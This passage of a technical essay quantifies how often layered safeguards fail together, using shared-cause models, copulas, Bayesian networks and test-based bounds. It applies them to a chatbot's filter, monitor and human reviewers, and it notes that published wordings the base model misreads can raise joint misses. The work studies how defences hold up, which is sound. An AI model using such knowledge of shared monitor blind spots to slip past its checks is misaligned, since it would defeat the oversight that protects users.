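They tried it on two emergency diesel generators, each with a brass coupling in the system that supplies oil to its turbocharger. Vibration slowly cracks the coupling, and a poor repair can leave it misaligned, which makes the cracking worse. The simulation covered 40 years in 12-hour steps and recorded at each step whether neither, one or both couplings had cracked through. The researchers then converted these counts into an alpha factor.

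The average α₂ was about 0.0023, one-sixth of the industry value of 0.0138 for the generators. But only one of the 52 generator failures in the historical record involved this part, so the researchers kept the industry value for the other 51:

α₂ = (1 × 0.0023 + 51 × 0.0138) / 52 = 0.0136

This work lowered the generators' alpha factor by 1.6 per cent. In a second scenario, the researchers assumed that the coupling represented a broader class of parts responsible for three of the failures, which lowered the factor by 4.8 per cent, to 0.0131.

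Uncertainty about how often crews make imperfect repairs contributed far more to the uncertainty in α₂ than the physics of cracking did. A plant manager could act on this result by checking repairs more carefully, but couldn't learn to do so from the industry average.

The low value of 0.0023 deserves more caution, because it may mean either that these couplings seldom fail together or that the simulation omits some of the ways they do. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that data for checking such a simulation directly are generally unavailable. They express the uncertainty as a probability box, a pair of curves that bound the distribution of α₂, but those curves also depend on which mechanisms they chose to model. In July 2026 the three journal papers on the full method were still under review.

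### Conditioning on what the safeguards share

A shared cause often makes failure more likely without making it certain. For example, requests in an obscure dialect might get past each safeguard half the time. The event S in the tree above cannot represent this, because both safeguards fail whenever S occurs.

Tolo and Andrews (2024), in *Fault Tree Analysis Including Component Dependencies*, call the assumption of independence the most critical limitation of traditional fault trees. Their remedy is Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory, which they extend from single components to whole subsystems in *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025). For a single tree, the method works as follows:

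1. Sort the basic events into dependency groups, so that events in different groups are independent.
2. For each group, find the probability of every combination of failures, either from data or from a separate model of how the components affect each other.
3. Convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a branching chart that takes the basic events one at a time, with one branch for "occurred" and one for "did not occur".
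4. For each path that leads to the top event, multiply the probabilities of the independent events by the joint probability that each group contributes.
5. Add up the paths, which cannot overlap.

The separate model in step 2 can cover dependence that has no shared cause. In one example, a component takes over the work of two others when they fail, and the extra load makes it more likely to fail too. The chatbot's reviewers would be in a similar position if the monitor broke down and all its work went to their queue.

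When two subsystems share components, Tolo and Andrews condition on the state of those components. Once an analyst fixes the state of everything the subsystems share, their remaining failures are independent, and multiplying is correct again. Suppose the chatbot's filter and monitor share two things. They run on one server, which is overloaded for 0.2 per cent of requests, and both then fail. They also have the same difficulty with 4 per cent of harmful requests, each of which gets past either safeguard with probability 0.5. On all other requests each misses 3 per cent. The analyst lists the four possible states, multiplies the two failure probabilities within each state, and weights the result by the probability of that state:

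| Server | Request | Probability of state | Filter fails | Monitor fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | Hard | 0.00008 | 1 | 1 | 0.00008 |
| Overloaded | Ordinary | 0.00192 | 1 | 1 | 0.00192 |
| Normal | Hard | 0.03992 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00998 |
| Normal | Ordinary | 0.95808 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00086 |

The contributions add up to a joint failure probability of 0.0128, five times the product of the safeguards' individual failure probabilities (0.0507 each). Nearly four-fifths of the joint probability comes from hard requests on a normal server, which suggests that a better server would help much less than a monitor with different blind spots.

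The weights are necessary. The final formula in the 2025 paper omits them and, taken literally, would give a joint probability above 1 for the paper's own example. In the table here, the unweighted products would add up to 2.25.

The table doubles in length with every shared component.

### Turning the tree into a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain event and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the event's probability for each combination of its causes. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete outcome.

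To translate a fault tree into a Bayesian network, the analyst turns each basic event into a node with no incoming arrows, and each gate into a node with arrows from its inputs. The table for an AND gate contains 1 where all the inputs have occurred and 0 everywhere else. The table for an OR gate contains 0 where none of the inputs has occurred and 1 everywhere else. At this stage the network gives the same answer as the tree. The analyst can then add arrows that the tree could not show, for example from "hard request" to both "filter fails" and "monitor fails", with probabilities of 0.5 or 0.03 in the tables. The result for the chatbot is again 0.0128, because the network computes the same weighted sum.

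Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, apply the translation to a self-parking car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They start from a fault tree for a collision and add nodes for rain, fog, lighting and speed. While the car is moving, sensor readings of these conditions update the estimate of how safely the detector is working. The system is a proof of concept, and experts provide most of the initial probabilities. The paper also describes the AND gate as the product of its input probabilities. This is correct only for independent inputs, while the table of ones and zeros is also correct for dependent ones.

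Updating would be useful for the chatbot too. If the service could recognise a hard request on arrival, the estimated probability that both safeguards would miss it would rise from about 1 per cent to 25 per cent, and the company could send every such request to a reviewer. The network also works backwards from effects to causes. If the filter misses a request, the probability that the request was hard rises from 4 per cent to about 40 per cent.

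### Applying the models to AI safeguards

Shared basic events, conditioning and Bayesian networks cover only the causes that someone has named. An event record also covers unnamed causes. The nuclear database, for example, has a code for failures whose cause is unknown, and these failures still count towards the alpha factors.

To estimate alpha factors for a chatbot, a company would need a similar record of how many safeguards failed on each harmful request, kept over a long period and for comparable systems. Operators are unlikely to miss a pump that does not start, but a harmful request that gets past every safeguard may go unnoticed unless somebody complains. The record is therefore most likely to omit the failures that matter most to the estimate. Without such a record, a β of 0.1 for two monitors is a guess that experience with pumps does not support.

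The nuclear industry has not solved this problem for its own software either. Ma and colleagues report that the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory in fiscal year 2024 to explore whether operating experience could supply common-cause parameters for digital control systems, and that the study is unfinished. They distinguish between redundant software failing from the same cause and a single digital failure disabling several pieces of equipment, and they recommend including the second kind of dependence explicitly in the risk model. For the chatbot, the shared server therefore belongs in the tree as an event, but the effect of weaknesses in the shared base model still has to be estimated.

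It is also unclear which AI systems belong in the same group. NRC guidance describes a common-cause group as components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, and warns that uncertainty can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for joint failure. Two monitors from different vendors differ in manufacturer, but the vendors may have trained them on much the same text. A 15-year data window makes sense for valves, but an AI company may replace a model within months, and the old failure counts would then be for a model no longer in use.

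Attackers can raise the probability of S, a problem that does not arise with the records of worn pumps. The 0.01 for S is the share of the harmful requests people send that the base model misreads. Once somebody publishes a wording that the model misreads, that share can rise quickly without any change to the safeguards.

An analyst can allow for unnamed shared causes by applying a β to the failures that the named causes don't explain. In the tree with the shared base model, the remaining misses F′ and M′ have probability 0.0404 each. If a tenth of that came from unidentified shared causes, the joint probability would rise by about a third, from 0.0116 to 0.0153. Estimating this β from all past joint failures would count some of them twice, because they include failures due to the base model, which the tree already counts separately.

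## How does a copula give a joint failure probability?

A copula is a function that takes the probability of each failure alone and returns the probability that they all happen together. It describes only how the failures depend on each other, so an analyst can estimate their separate probabilities first and add the dependence afterwards. For two failures, the dependence is a single number, usually the failure correlation φ. Shared-cause models get the equivalent number from a named cause or a long event record. A copula requires neither, but the analyst still needs some source for φ.

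### From a correlation to a joint probability

Write *a* for P(A) and *b* for P(B), and score each failure 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both failures occur, so its average is P(A and B). The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, or P(A and B) − *ab*. A score with average *a* has standard deviation √(a(1−a)). The Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

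φ = (P(A and B) − ab) / √(a(1−a)b(1−b))

Rearranging this gives

P(A and B) = ab + φ√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

The formula is exact for any two yes-or-no failures. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1995 paper by Lucas on credit defaults. The formula also gave the earlier figure of 0.0167 for two failures that each have probability 0.05, with a correlation of 0.298.

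The failure probabilities *a* and *b* can restrict φ to a narrower range than −1 to 1. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, a correlation of −1 would give an impossible joint probability of −0.123. The Fréchet bounds for this pair are 0 and 0.2, and substituting them into the first formula gives a range for φ of −0.327 to 0.763. φ can reach 1 only if the two failures are equally likely.

The upper limit can be surprisingly low when one safeguard is much better than the other. For failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, φ cannot exceed 0.30. Many people would call a correlation of 0.30 weak, but here it means that the weaker safeguard fails every time the stronger one does. Erdely (2024), in *A subcopula characterization of dependence for the Multivariate Bernoulli Distribution*, uses a measure that avoids this trap. For positive dependence, it divides the excess over the product by the largest excess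 possible:

μ = (P(A and B) − ab) / (min(a, b) − ab)

This is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that overlap as much as they can. When the two probabilities are equal, μ and φ are the same.

A small φ has a large effect on rare failures. The table shows two equally likely failures with a correlation of 0.01.

| Probability of each failure | Both, if independent | Both, if φ = 0.01 | Increase |
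|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0109 | 1.09 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000199 | 2 times |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000011 | 11 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000101 | 101 times |

If both failures have probability *p*, then P(B|A) is p + φ(1 − p), so when *p* is small the correlation adds almost its full value to P(B|A). In the last row, P(B|A) rises from 0.0001 to 0.0101. A test of 10,000 requests would almost certainly show no joint failures, with or without the correlation. Negative dependence cannot offset the error, because the lowest possible φ for this pair is −0.0001.

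The correlation is closely related to β, the share of a component's failures that have a shared cause. If *r* is the probability that a component fails for reasons of its own, then

φ = β(1 − r)

For the filter and monitor built on one base model, β was 0.2 and *r* was 0.0404, so φ is 0.192. When failures are rare, a φ of 0.01 means that about one failure in a hundred has a shared cause. The beta-factor model also predicts how often three or more components fail together, while φ describes only a pair.

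### Sklar's theorem

Most filters and monitors calculate a score for each request and block it if the score crosses a threshold. Suppose an analyst ranks a large set of harmful requests from hardest to easiest for the filter to catch, and gives each one a position between 0 and 1. A filter that misses 5 per cent of the requests misses those with positions up to 0.05. The analyst then makes a second ranking for the monitor. The copula C(*u*, *v*) is the share of requests that are among both the hardest fraction *u* for the filter and the hardest fraction *v* for the monitor. If the monitor also misses 5 per cent, the share of requests that both safeguards miss is C(0.05, 0.05).

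If the two rankings are unrelated, C(u, v) is the product *uv*. If they are identical, C(u, v) is the smaller of *u* and *v*, which is the upper Fréchet bound. If one ranking is the reverse of the other, C(u, v) is the lower Fréchet bound.

Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that this construction always works. Let F(x) be the probability that a quantity X is at most *x*, and G(y) the probability that Y is at most *y*. Sklar's theorem states that there is always a copula C for which

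P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

Conversely, any copula combined with any F and G gives a valid joint distribution. If X and Y are the times at which two components fail, C(F(t), G(t)) is the probability that both have failed by time *t*. Only one copula fits the joint distribution of X and Y if both are continuous.

### Four families of copula

A copula family is a formula for C with an adjustable parameter that sets the strength of dependence. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025), a study of connected cars, uses the four families in the table below and a fifth, the t family. The t family resembles the Gaussian but has more agreement at both ends of the rankings.

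Analysts often set the parameter from Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings match. Here, one ranks requests by how hard they are for the filter, and the other by how hard they are for the monitor. τ is the share of pairs of requests that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.5 means that three pairs in four are in the same order. The last column gives the joint failure probability when τ is 0.5 and each safeguard fails with probability 0.01.

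| Family | C(u, v) | Parameter for τ = 0.5 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton | (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ) | θ = 2 | 0.0071 |
| Gaussian | N_ρ(N⁻¹(u), N⁻¹(v)) | ρ = 0.707 | 0.0027 |
| Gumbel | exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)) | θ = 2 | 0.0015 |
| Frank | −(1/θ) ln[1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1)/(e^(−θ) − 1)] | θ = 5.74 | 0.0005 |
| Independence | uv | none (τ = 0) | 0.0001 |

In the Gaussian formula, N is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable and N_ρ is the joint distribution of two such variables with correlation ρ. This ρ is much larger than the correlation between the failures, which is 0.27 in this example.

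With the same marginal probabilities and the same τ, the joint probability under Clayton is 13 times that under Frank, because the families differ in where the rankings agree most. Clayton concentrates agreement among the hardest requests, which cause the failures, while Gumbel concentrates it among the easiest. Frank doesn't concentrate it at either end. Dependence under a Gaussian copula also fades at the extremes, but more slowly than under Frank. Banks used Gaussian copulas to price bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis, and critics later blamed the method for understating how many loans could default together.

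The joint failure probability also depends on the direction of the ranking. If the analyst ranks requests from easiest to hardest, so that a safeguard fails at positions above 0.99, the Gumbel copula gives 0.0059 and the Clayton copula gives 0.0003, while the Gaussian and Frank results stay the same. An analyst who reports "a Gumbel copula with τ = 0.5" should therefore also report which end of the scale counts as failure.

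### What a pass-or-fail test can settle

A log of passes and failures contains much less information than two full rankings. It records how often each safeguard fails and how often both fail together, which gives the value of the copula at one point, C(a, b). Erdely uses the term "subcopula" for the part of the copula that the data determine. For two yes-or-no failures, the subcopula's only free value is the joint probability, which can be anything between the Fréchet bounds.

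Any copula family that can produce the observed joint probability will therefore fit the log perfectly. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024), which uses copulas to decide which entries of a dataset to delete, makes the same point about yes-or-no variables. *Sklar's Theorem and Quantum State Reconstruction from All-Context Dependence* (2026) studies yes-or-no measurements in physics and uses odds ratios instead, to avoid choosing arbitrarily among the many copulas that fit.

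Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, questions whether copula modelling is sound for discrete data at all. He argues that the lack of a unique copula causes serious inconsistencies, which much of the literature plays down. This criticism matters little if the analyst only wants the joint probability at the tested settings, since every fitted family reproduces the test result there, but it matters much more if the analyst uses the fitted family to predict something the test did not cover.

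For example, suppose the chatbot's filter and monitor each miss 5 per cent of harmful requests, and tests show that both miss one request in 60. An analyst fits each family to that result. The company then tightens both thresholds until each safeguard misses 1 per cent, and later 0.1 per cent. These are the predicted joint failures per million harmful requests:

| Model | Each misses 5% (tested) | Each misses 1% | Each misses 0.1% |
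|---|---|---|---|
| φ stays at 0.298 | 16,700 | 3,100 | 300 |
| Clayton | 16,700 | 3,000 | 280 |
| Gaussian | 16,700 | 2,100 | 110 |
| Gumbel | 16,700 | 1,800 | 79 |
| Frank | 16,700 | 900 | 10 |
| Independence | 2,500 | 100 | 1 |

At 1 per cent, the four families' joint failure probabilities differ by a factor of about three, compared with 13 when the families shared only a value of τ. One measured joint failure rate near the setting of interest is therefore more useful than a general measure of agreement. At 0.1 per cent, the families differ by a factor of almost 30, and we cannot tell from the test result which is right. The monitor still misses 28 per cent of the requests that get past the filter under Clayton, but only 1 per cent under Frank.

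Extrapolating to later times creates the same problem. Even if an analyst knows how often two components have both failed by the end of one year, the estimate for ten years still depends on which copula family the analyst chooses.

The company could narrow the choice of copula family by recording the safeguards' scores as well as their verdicts. The scores are nearly continuous, so their copula is essentially unique, and the analyst can check each family against the data. But most of the data will come from requests that are easy for both safeguards, and a family can fit those well and still be wrong about the hardest 0.1 per cent.

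Erdely shows that three yes-or-no failures need a dependence parameter for each pair and one more for all three together. Choosing a copula family with a single parameter fixes that last parameter once the pairs are fitted. In an earlier example, three safeguards each failed with probability 0.1 and each pair failed together with probability 0.02, so the probability that all three failed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02. When fitted to the same pairs, the Frank copula gives a triple-failure probability of 0.0043, the Gumbel copula gives 0.0048 and the Clayton copula gives 0.0058.

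These three results are all close to 0.005 because the three families extend the pairwise pattern to triples in a similar way. The data do not require that extension, so the agreement does not show that 0.005 is right or that the choice of family hardly matters. The probability of a triple failure could be three or four times as high as any of the three results.

### The correlated AND gate

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues build the correlation formula into a gate for fault trees. The analyst enters two failure probabilities and a correlation, and the gate does one of three things:

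- If the correlation is within the possible range for those probabilities, the gate returns ab + φ√(a(1−a)b(1−b)).
- If it is above the range, the gate returns the upper Fréchet bound.
- If it is below the range, the gate returns the lower Fréchet bound.

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that the gate is itself a copula family. Their main results don't depend on this claim, only on the fact that the gate's output never falls when either probability or the correlation rises.

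This property makes it easy to use ranges as inputs. The lowest joint probability comes from the lowest value of every input, and the highest comes from the highest. In their example, one failure has a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, the other between 0.45 and 0.5, and the correlation lies between −0.2 and 0.4:

lowest = 0.2 × 0.45 − 0.2 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.55) = 0.0502

highest = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2417

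Independence would give 0.09 to 0.15, and unknown dependence would give the Fréchet bounds, 0 to 0.3. With the gate, an analyst who can defend a rough range for the correlation gets a narrower result than those bounds without assuming independence.

For the chatbot, suppose the filter and the monitor each miss between 4 and 6 per cent of harmful requests and their correlation is between 0.1 and 0.3. The gate gives a joint probability between 0.0054 and 0.0205. Even the lowest value is about twice 0.0025, the product of two 5 per cent miss rates.

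An OR gate follows from the AND gate, because "at least one fails" is the opposite of "both work". Reversing one event changes the sign of its correlation with the other, and reversing both changes it back, so

P(A or B) = 1 − C_φ(1 − a, 1 − b)

where C_φ is the correlated AND gate. For the ranges in the example, this gives a probability between 0.480 and 0.696. At an OR gate the lowest value comes from the highest correlation.

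The gate accepts correlations that are impossible for the given failure probabilities. For failures with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the maximum correlation is 0.76. If an analyst enters 0.9, the gate returns a joint probability of 0.2 without flagging the mistake. Software that uses the gate should at least print a warning.

The other difficulty arises when one gate feeds into another. To add the human reviewers to the chatbot's tree, the analyst needs the correlation between "the filter and the monitor both fail" and "review fails". Testing every pair of safeguards does not give this correlation. Suppose the filter and monitor both fail on one request in 60, and review fails on 4.96 per cent of requests. The probability that a harmful answer gets out is 0.0008 if the correlation is zero and 0.0036 if it is only 0.1. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues assign a separate correlation or range to each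 gate when they apply the method to a pressure tank. This is sensible, but the analyst needs evidence for each one.

### Hardware faults and cyberattacks in cars

Li, Liu and Li apply copulas to a driver-assistance system that can fail because its hardware breaks down or because an attacker takes control of the system. The two failures may be dependent, because an attack can cause a malfunction and a malfunction can weaken the system's defences.

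The model first treats each failure separately. The probability of a hardware fault by time *t* follows a Weibull distribution, a standard model in which the failure rate can fall, stay constant or rise with age. Attack attempts become more frequent over time and more likely to succeed as the attacker learns, until the manufacturer releases a security patch. The copula then combines the probabilities of a hardware fault and a successful attack to give the chance that both have happened by time *t*. They need not happen at the same moment, so if an attacker compromises a car on Monday and its hardware breaks down on Friday, that counts as a joint failure.

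Li and colleagues assumed the dependence parameter because, they say, no available dataset records cyberattacks and hardware faults in the same component. They tried a range of values in simulations. They fit the growth in attack attempts to data from a competition in which 48 teams attacked driver-assistance systems for 72 hours. No team succeeded, so Li and colleagues also had to assume the initial probability that an attempt succeeds.

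With a constant hardware failure rate, the model gives a probability of 0.0018 for a hardware fault within 200 hours and 0.441 for a successful attack. Some of the resulting joint probabilities are:

| Assumed dependence | Both failures within 200 hours |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, ρ = −0.65 | 0.000004 |
| Independence | 0.00080 |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.5 (τ = 0.33) | 0.00150 |
| Clayton, θ = 1 (τ = 0.33) | 0.00182 |

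Positive dependence raises the joint probability by a factor of at most 2.3, mainly because a successful attack is so likely in the model. The joint probability cannot exceed 0.0018, the probability of a hardware fault, and assuming independence already gives 44 per cent of that. If the probability of a successful attack were 0.001 instead, dependence could raise the joint probability by a factor of up to about 550. The small effect in the study is therefore no reason to ignore dependence between two rare failures.

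Even weak dependence can have a large effect in the Clayton family. In the simulation of hardware that wears out with age, a fault within the first 200 hours has a probability of about four in a billion. A Clayton parameter of 0.1, which corresponds to a τ of 0.05, doubles the joint probability compared with independence. A τ that small would be hard to detect even with a good dataset.

The study also found that early patches help less when dependence is strong. In the weakly dependent Gaussian model, delaying the patch from 24 to 48 hours doubled the joint failure probability at 200 hours. The effect was smaller in the Gumbel and Clayton models, where the researchers assumed stronger dependence. In those models, the joint probability was already close to its upper limit, the probability of a hardware fault, which a patch does not change. This conclusion follows from the model's arithmetic,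 so a manufacturer would need to estimate the actual dependence in its cars to know whether it applies to them.

### Interpolating between the product and the worst layer

When analysts have no correlation to enter, they sometimes use a shortcut that slides between independence and complete dependence. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, a proposal for protecting government chatbots with seven layers of defence, estimates the chance that an attack gets through as

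P = (product of all layers)^(1−ρ) × (worst layer)^ρ

with ρ running from 0 to 1. Patil presents the formula as a heuristic and states that the correlation between layers still needs to be measured.

The shortcut formula treats ρ as a correlation but gives the wrong joint probability for that correlation. For two layers that each fail with probability 0.1, a ρ of 0.5 gives √(0.01 × 0.1), or 0.032, whereas the correlation formula gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.055. The gap is larger in relative terms when failures are rare. If each layer fails with probability 0.0001 and the correlation is 0.01, the shortcut gives a joint probability 10 per cent higher than under independence, but the true value is about a hundred times higher.

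For two equally likely failures, the correlation formula is an ordinary weighted average of the product and the single-layer probability, with weights 1 − φ and φ. The shortcut is a weighted geometric average of the same two numbers, which is lower unless the weight is 0 or 1, so it understates the effect of any partial correlation.

The shortcut can also overestimate the joint failure probability when the layers have different failure probabilities. Patil's example has four layers, which an attack gets past with probabilities 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05. If the "worst layer" is the one that fails most often, the shortcut gives 0.30 at ρ = 1. That is six times the upper Fréchet bound, which is the lowest of the four probabilities, the human reviewers' 0.05.

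The published results do not match the formula either. The last column below gives an alternative, the ordinary weighted average of the product and the smallest layer probability.

| ρ | Shortcut, calculated from the formula | Figure published by Patil | Ordinary weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.32% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 4.3% | 8.2% | 3.5% |
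| 1 | 30% | none | 5% |

The published 8.2 per cent is impossible for these layers. Patil uses it to argue that even strongly correlated layers are much better than a single layer that attackers defeat more than 90 per cent of the time. If the layer probabilities were right, that conclusion would still hold, but only because the reviewers alone would stop 95 per cent of attacks.

Patil also offers an upper bound, which multiplies the product of the layers' failure probabilities by a correction for how much information each pair of layers shares. This bound can be too low. Two identical layers that each fail with probability 0.1 always fail together, so their joint failure probability is 0.1, but the bound gives 0.011. For the four layers in the example, the bound cannot exceed 0.1 per cent even if they share all their information, which contradicts the 8.2 per cent in the same paper.

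The ordinary weighted average is as easy to calculate as the shortcut and always stays within the Fréchet bounds. It corresponds to failures that overlap as much as possible on a share ρ of occasions and are independent on the rest. For two layers, ρ equals Erdely's μ, which an analyst can measure with a shared test. For four layers, the average represents only one of many possible patterns of overlap, so an analyst without joint test data should also report the 5 per cent bound.

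## What can a few observations support?

Bounds, shared-cause models and copulas all start from the failure probability of each safeguard. Analysts usually have to estimate these probabilities from tests, and a few hundred tests can leave an estimate uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

### No failures in *n* trials

Suppose the company sends the chatbot *n* harmful requests, drawn independently from the kind it expects in use, and no harmful answer gets out. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

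(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| To bound the rate below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test series in 20 would have no failures. The chatbot's safety case claims a rate below one in 5,000. Supporting that claim would take about 15,000 trials of the whole system without a harmful answer, or about 23,700 if one answer were harmful.

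If the filter and the monitor fail independently, their joint failure rate is the product of their separate rates, and 150 clean trials of each are enough to bound it at 0.0001. A direct test would need almost 30,000 trials. Of all the pairs of rates whose product is 0.0001, the pair most likely to produce a clean record is 0.01 and 0.01, and even those rates would produce 300 clean trials only 4.9 per cent of the time.

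Without the assumption of independence, the bound on the joint miss rate would be 0.02, about 200 times higher, even if the company ran the same 150 requests through both safeguards and neither missed any.

Running the monitor only on requests that the filter has missed, as suggested earlier, takes less work and does not assume independence. If the filter is known to miss 5 per cent of harmful requests, the joint rate is below 0.0001 when the monitor misses fewer than 0.2 per cent of the requests that get past the filter. About 1,500 trials without a miss by the monitor would show this. The company would still have to put some 30,000 harmful requests through the filter to collect 1,500 that it misses, but that step is automatic.

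### When some trials fail

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, gives a range for the failure rate after any number of failures. For *x* failures in *n* trials, the 95 per cent limits are the rates that satisfy

P(x or more failures, at the lower limit) = 0.025

P(x or fewer failures, at the upper limit) = 0.025

If there are no failures, the lower limit is zero. The interval contains the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that rate is.

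| Failures | Trials | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 to 0.036 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.016 to 0.113 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.037 to 0.065 |

After n trials with no failures, the upper limit of the two-sided 95 per cent interval is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for the one-sided limit, because the two-sided interval allows 2.5 per cent for error in each direction instead of 5 per cent in one. A safety case should specify which limit it uses.

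Suppose the filter and the monitor each missed 5 requests in 100. Multiplying their lower limits gives a joint miss rate of 0.0003, and multiplying their upper limits gives 0.013. This nearly fiftyfold range still assumes that the failures are independent.

### Probability boxes and confidence boxes

An interval gives only two numbers, at one chosen confidence level. A probability box gives more information because its two curves bound the whole cumulative distribution, so it gives a range for the probability that the failure rate is below any chosen value.

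A confidence box is a probability box calculated from test results. For *x* failures in *n* trials, its edges are beta distributions, which are commonly used to describe an unknown probability. The left edge has parameters *x* and *n* − *x* + 1, and the right edge has parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*. Together they give the Clopper–Pearson limits at every confidence level. If no trial fails, the left edge lies at zero and the right edge is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure probability. With 299 trials and no failures, the right edge reaches 0.95 at *p* = 0.01, so the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 0.01.

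To pass two boxes through an AND gate, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Cut the right edge of each box into 100 slices of equal probability, and replace each slice by its highest value.
2. Put every slice from the first box through the gate with every slice from the second, which gives 10,000 joint probabilities of equal weight.
3. Sort the results. They form the right edge of the output box.
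4. Repeat with the left edges, using the lowest value of each slice.

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues do this with their correlated AND gate, so the analyst can also enter a range for the failure correlation.

Giving all 10,000 pairs the same weight also assumes that the analyst's two estimates are independent. This assumption can be wrong even when the failures themselves are independent.

### Dependence between estimates

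Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that the filter and the monitor each miss one harmful request in 100. The analyst assigns the other 10 per cent to the possibility that people are using a new style of attack and each safeguard misses half of the harmful requests. In both cases, the failures are independent once the miss rates are known.

The expected rate for each safeguard is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, and the product of the two expected rates is 0.0035. But the expected joint probability is

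0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0251

This is seven times the product. There is no event-level dependence here, meaning dependence between the failures themselves. The difference comes entirely from estimate-level dependence, which is dependence between our uncertainties about the two rates. If one rate turns out to be bad, so does the other. In general,

expected joint probability = product of the expected rates + covariance of the two rates

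Tests of one safeguard can remove this kind of dependence. If the filter catches ten requests in a row from current users, the probability of the bad case falls from 10 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, and the expected joint probability falls to 0.00013, even though nobody has tested the monitor. The requests have to come from current use, because ten more questions from an old benchmark would not show whether the filter catches a new style of attack. Testing each safeguard separately, however many times, cannot reveal event-level dependence.

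Miralles-Dolz and colleagues call the two kinds lower-level and upper-level dependence. They say that analysts generally assume independence at the upper level, and that the assumption made there can affect the result as much as the event correlation does. Their example uses two small samples, of 6 and 20 trials, both with high event rates. For safeguards that seldom fail, the relative size of the two effects can be quite different. The next table assumes 299 trials of the filter and 299 of the monitor, all without failures, and gives the 95th percentile of the joint probability on the right edge of the output box.

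| Dependence between the failures | Estimates independent | Estimates rise and fall together | Any dependence between estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.000045 | 0.00010 | 0.00015 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 | 0.0014 |
| Overlap as much as possible | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving across a row changes the answer by a factor of about two or three, while moving down a column changes it by a factor of 70 to 110. With this much clean data, neither rate is likely to be very high, so the possibility that both are high matters less. Estimate-level dependence mattered much more in the earlier example, where the analyst thought that both safeguards might miss half of all harmful requests.

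Nuclear analysts meet the same problem when two components' failure rates come from one shared distribution. Wilson and Hunt (2000) argued that the usual treatment of such data is overly conservative, and that assuming the data are uncorrelated gives a more realistic but still conservative answer. I would need to know what the distribution describes before accepting that.

If the probability distribution for a valve's failure rate describes real differences between individual valves, each valve's rate is a separate draw, and the probability that both valves fail is the product of their expected rates. If the distribution describes uncertainty about a single rate that both valves share, the expected probability that both fail is the average of the squared rate, which is never lower than that product and can be much higher.

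### Do the wider bounds contain the right answer more often?

*Imprecise probabilistic subset simulation for rigorous bounding of the failure probability*, by Nikolov and Hristov, presents a benchmark that tested whether dropping the independence assumption improves calibration, meaning whether 95 per cent intervals contain the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. It estimates how often a computer model's output passes a modest threshold, then how often outputs that pass it also pass a higher one, and so on up to failure. It then multiplies these estimates together.

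Multiplying conditional probabilities is exact, but each probability is only an estimate. An earlier version of the method, designed for models with uncertain outputs, assumed that samples were independent within and between stages. Both assumptions are unrealistic, because all the samples come from one model and each stage starts from samples from the previous stage. Nikolov and Hristov replaced them with calculations that allow any dependence, so the final estimate is a probability box.

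They tried both versions on a standard test function with a failure probability of about 0.0066, according to ordinary subset simulation. In 100 repeats at one setting, the new version's 95 per cent intervals contained that value 51 times, and the old version's fewer than 10 times. A calibrated method's intervals would have contained it about 95 times. In both versions, the estimates varied by about 24 per cent from repeat to repeat, so they suspected a problem in the algorithm that the two share. Allowing for any dependence between estimates would not correct errors in the estimates themselves.

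### The worst prior that fits the assessor's beliefs

Analysts often know something about a system before they test it, such as how carefully its developers worked. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results, but it requires a prior, a full probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which few people can honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements of belief. It considers every prior consistent with them and gives the most pessimistic result.

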